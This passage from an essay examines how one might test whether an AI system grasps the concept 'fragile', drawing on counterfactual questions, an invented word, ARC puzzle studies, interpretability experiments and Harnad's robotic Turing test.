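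A system that has only memorised which things people call fragile should fail on unfamiliar cases. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa gives the example of asking in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass so that they balance. Language models get this right, although the question was presumably not in their training data.

Counterfactual questions go further by changing the facts. If glass bent like rubber, would movers still need to wrap the wineglasses? Or suppose a thin cup is packed in foam and would survive a fall. Most people would say the cup is still fragile, because the foam protects it without making it stronger. A system that had learned only that fragile things break when they fall would wrongly classify the cup as not fragile.

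A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' answers about physical scenes with their results on subtests of the perception and physics that the answers seemed to require. On some questions, passing all the subtests did not make a correct answer more likely, though it should have if the models relied on those abilities. In another set, success on questions about what a scene showed or what would happen next did not reliably predict success on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper presents these results as evidence of shortcuts. That is plausible, but the subtests may also demand more than the main question does, just as a person can know that a falling cup will break without being able to say how fast it is moving.

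Asking many related questions is a better way to expose shortcuts. Vafa and his co-workers trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and 99% of its directions were accurate. But the map they reconstructed from its answers had streets that didn't exist and routes that jumped across Central Park. For "fragile", researchers could ask about the same cup in many situations, such as on a shelf, in foam, under a book and in a dishwasher, and check whether one cup could behave in all the ways the system predicts. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so this test also needs a human baseline.

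### Learning a related word

A newly invented word removes the possibility that the system remembers how people use it. Suppose it reads three sentences:

- "Paper is tolvic, so don't pick up the letter until it dries."
- "Wineglasses aren't tolvic, since water does nothing to them."
- "The box was tolvic, and the bottom fell out in the rain."

Most people would guess that "tolvic" means something like "fragile when wet". They could then define it, say whether a biscuit is tolvic, suggest another example and correct someone who calls a brick tolvic. A system that can do all this can use what it has learned flexibly. It might have learned the word by matching it to a familiar idea about wet paper, but people learn many new words that way too.

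Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) test a similar ability without words. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) added five tasks for models to each puzzle: writing the rule as a program, recognising pairs that followed it, producing a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

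One study tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 published puzzles. These three models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Across all five models, a model passed every additional task on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The models often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five additional tasks only 1% to 8% of the time.

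Part of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tasks. A solver that passed each task 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its errors were independent, and Beger and colleagues report a baseline of this kind for each model. The human comparison is also limited. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the researchers kept it if at least one produced the right grid. This shows that people can solve the puzzles in the usual way, but not how often one person would pass all five additional tasks. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

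Performance also varied between attempts. GPT-5.4 passed all five additional tasks on 185 of the 400 published puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were among those it passed both times. A single attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill or has it reliably.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, dealt with this by testing each rule on ten grids instead of one. Their program generated 1,600 new puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", so models could not have memorised the answers. They tested only models whose weights are public. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

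These results suggest that models found a rule for some puzzles and applied it reliably, but did poorly on others. If a model had a 63% chance on every grid regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, and the actual rate was much higher. Models did well on concepts that depend on position, such as "center", and worst on those that involve counting or ordering.

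### Whether the errors are human

People make recognisable mistakes with the word "fragile". A child might use it for anything her parents tell her not to touch, and an adult might assume that a toughened windscreen is fragile because it is glass. Someone who correctly explained why eggs are fragile and then packed them under tins would be making a much stranger mistake.

There is some evidence that models make different errors from people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites work by Chacón Sartori in which models' coding errors differed systematically from those of human programmers. The ARC puzzles would allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have collected attempts by about 1,700 people. Beger and colleagues used some of the wrong answers to make convincing faulty examples. Researchers could also use the wrong answers to check whether models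 tend to produce the same wrong grids as people.

However, unusual errors may show only that a system's concepts are structured differently from people's, not that it lacks understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against dismissing a capacity because a machine doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way. Humanlike errors don't prove understanding either, since developers can train a system to imitate them. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test partly because it made mistakes like a person. Comparing a system's errors with people's is more useful for judging whether exams that work for people will work for it, which is more likely if the errors are similar.

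### Whether a state that tracks fragility drives the answers

Because researchers can read and change a model's internal states, they can test it without relying on its answers alone. They could look for a state that responds to fragile things in descriptions, pictures and several languages, then weaken it while the model plans how to pack a box of wineglasses. If the state works as a concept of fragility should, the model would stop wrapping the glasses, predicting that they will crack and recommending a soft cloth for cleaning them, but it would still describe them as transparent.

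That would not yet meet Titus's criterion, because the state might track only which words tend to occur near "fragile". Researchers could check this with texts in which the facts contradict the usual associations, such as one about a rubber wineglass and another about a shield that crumbles at a touch. If the state responded to the shield but not to the wineglass, and the system's packing changed accordingly, fragility would explain the behaviour better than the usual associations of "wineglass" and "shield" would.

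A system might pass the other tests without having any single state for fragility. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations of the ARC puzzles were grouped by the operation required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, rather than by concepts such as "inside and outside". Similarly, an AGI might have separate states for things that crack, things that tear and things to pick up gently, and combine them when it uses the word. Having one English word for fragility suggests a single state, but people may not have one either.

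### Picking out and handling fragile things

The octopus on the telegraph cable could talk about coconuts but couldn't find one, so it would fail T3, Harnad's robotic version of the Turing test, which tests perception and physical action as well as language. A robot asked to pack a kitchen, for example, would have to find the fragile things, hold an egg without dropping or breaking it, and explain what it was doing.

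A robot that handled everything gently would never break an egg, so the test needs harder cases. For example, the robot could be given two eggs that look identical, one of them steel. A person who picked up the steel egg would notice its weight, change her grip and stop calling it fragile. If the robot did the same, its use of the word would depend on the object and not only on other words. The same system must also do both the talking and the handling. A language model with a separate gripper that adjusts its own force would not pass in the sense Harnad intends, because nothing would connect the word "fragile" with the grip.

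Failing the test proves much less than passing it, because someone who is paralysed and has lost her sense of touch can still understand "fragile". It would be unfair to fail an AGI just because it has no hands, unless there is an independent reason to think it needed them to learn the word. A defender of the test can reply that the paralysed person once handled things, or at least has other senses, but that reply appeals to her history rather than to what she can do now.

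Passing T3 would not satisfy everyone either. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that we assume someone who remarks "It's raining" has felt rain on her skin. A robot could detect rain and go indoors, but T3 would not show whether it felt the rain.

### Who should accept each test

The table labels the five views "use," "form," "relations," "history," and "body or experience." It lists "body" alone where only the claim about bodies applies.

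| Test | Views that accept it as evidence | How a system without grasp might pass | How a person with grasp might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies its own definition | Use, relations | It has memorised the definition and the usual examples | She makes a slip or can't put the definition into words |
| Handles new and counterfactual cases | Use, relations | It uses shortcuts that happen to work | She lacks other knowledge or misunderstands the imagined case |
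| Learns a related word | Use, relations | It matches the word to a familiar phrase | She misses or forgets a clue |
| Makes humanlike errors | Relations, but only weakly | It has learned to imitate human mistakes | She is an expert or makes unusual mistakes |
| Has an internal state for fragility that drives its answers | Relations; use, in its modest version; history, in part | The state tracks how people write about fragile things | Her brain organises the information in a way the method misses |
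| Picks out and handles fragile things | Use; form, for Harnad; body; history, if the system learned from handling things | It follows narrow rules for a few objects | She is paralysed or has no sense of touch |

Someone who thinks meaning requires experience would not consider any of these tests sufficient. Someone who thinks it depends on a system's history would also want to know how the system acquired the relevant state, which its present behaviour can't show.

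### What remains once an AGI passes

By definition, an AGI with no obvious gaps in ability would apply its own definition of "fragile", answer questions about rubber glass and learn "tolvic" as easily as a person. The Potemkin results are therefore evidence about the models tested, and don't show that a more capable system would have the same fault. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply abstract human rights to people's lives, gives some reason to expect such gaps to shrink. All 15 models scored higher for comprehending a situation than for reasoning about what it permitted. The gap averaged 24%, but was only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, the model with the highest scores on both. These figures come from a judge's ratings on a five-point scale, so they are less exact than a count of right answers.

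An AGI could match people's abilities and still make different mistakes. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes too, we learn nothing more from its errors. Handling fragile things would separate a text-only AGI from most people, but only until it learned to use a robot body. After that, everyone could agree about what the AGI can do with the word "fragile" and still disagree about whether it grasps the word's meaning. The remaining disagreement would be about its internal organisation, its history and whether it has experiences.

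Developers can already examine a model's internal organisation to some extent. Researchers could try the rubber wineglass experiment on any model with public weights, but the companies with the most capable models would have to run it themselves or give others access. A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, since the AGI might divide up the world differently or the method might have missed the relevant state.

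Developers can examine a model's history if they keep records of the data they used and what they rewarded. They can also save copies of the model during training to see when a state appeared and whether it helped the model succeed. Tracing one state back through trillions of tokens would be very difficult. Even a complete record would not show whether grasp depends on history, because two models with identical weights and different pasts would give the same results in all six tests.

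Researchers have no accepted way to test for experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. It says that language models have no phenomenal consciousness. That may be true, but none of the six tests could show it. Harnad argues that the deepest difficulty would remain even if an all-knowing being told us that the robot packing the eggs does feel something, because we would still not know how or why it does.
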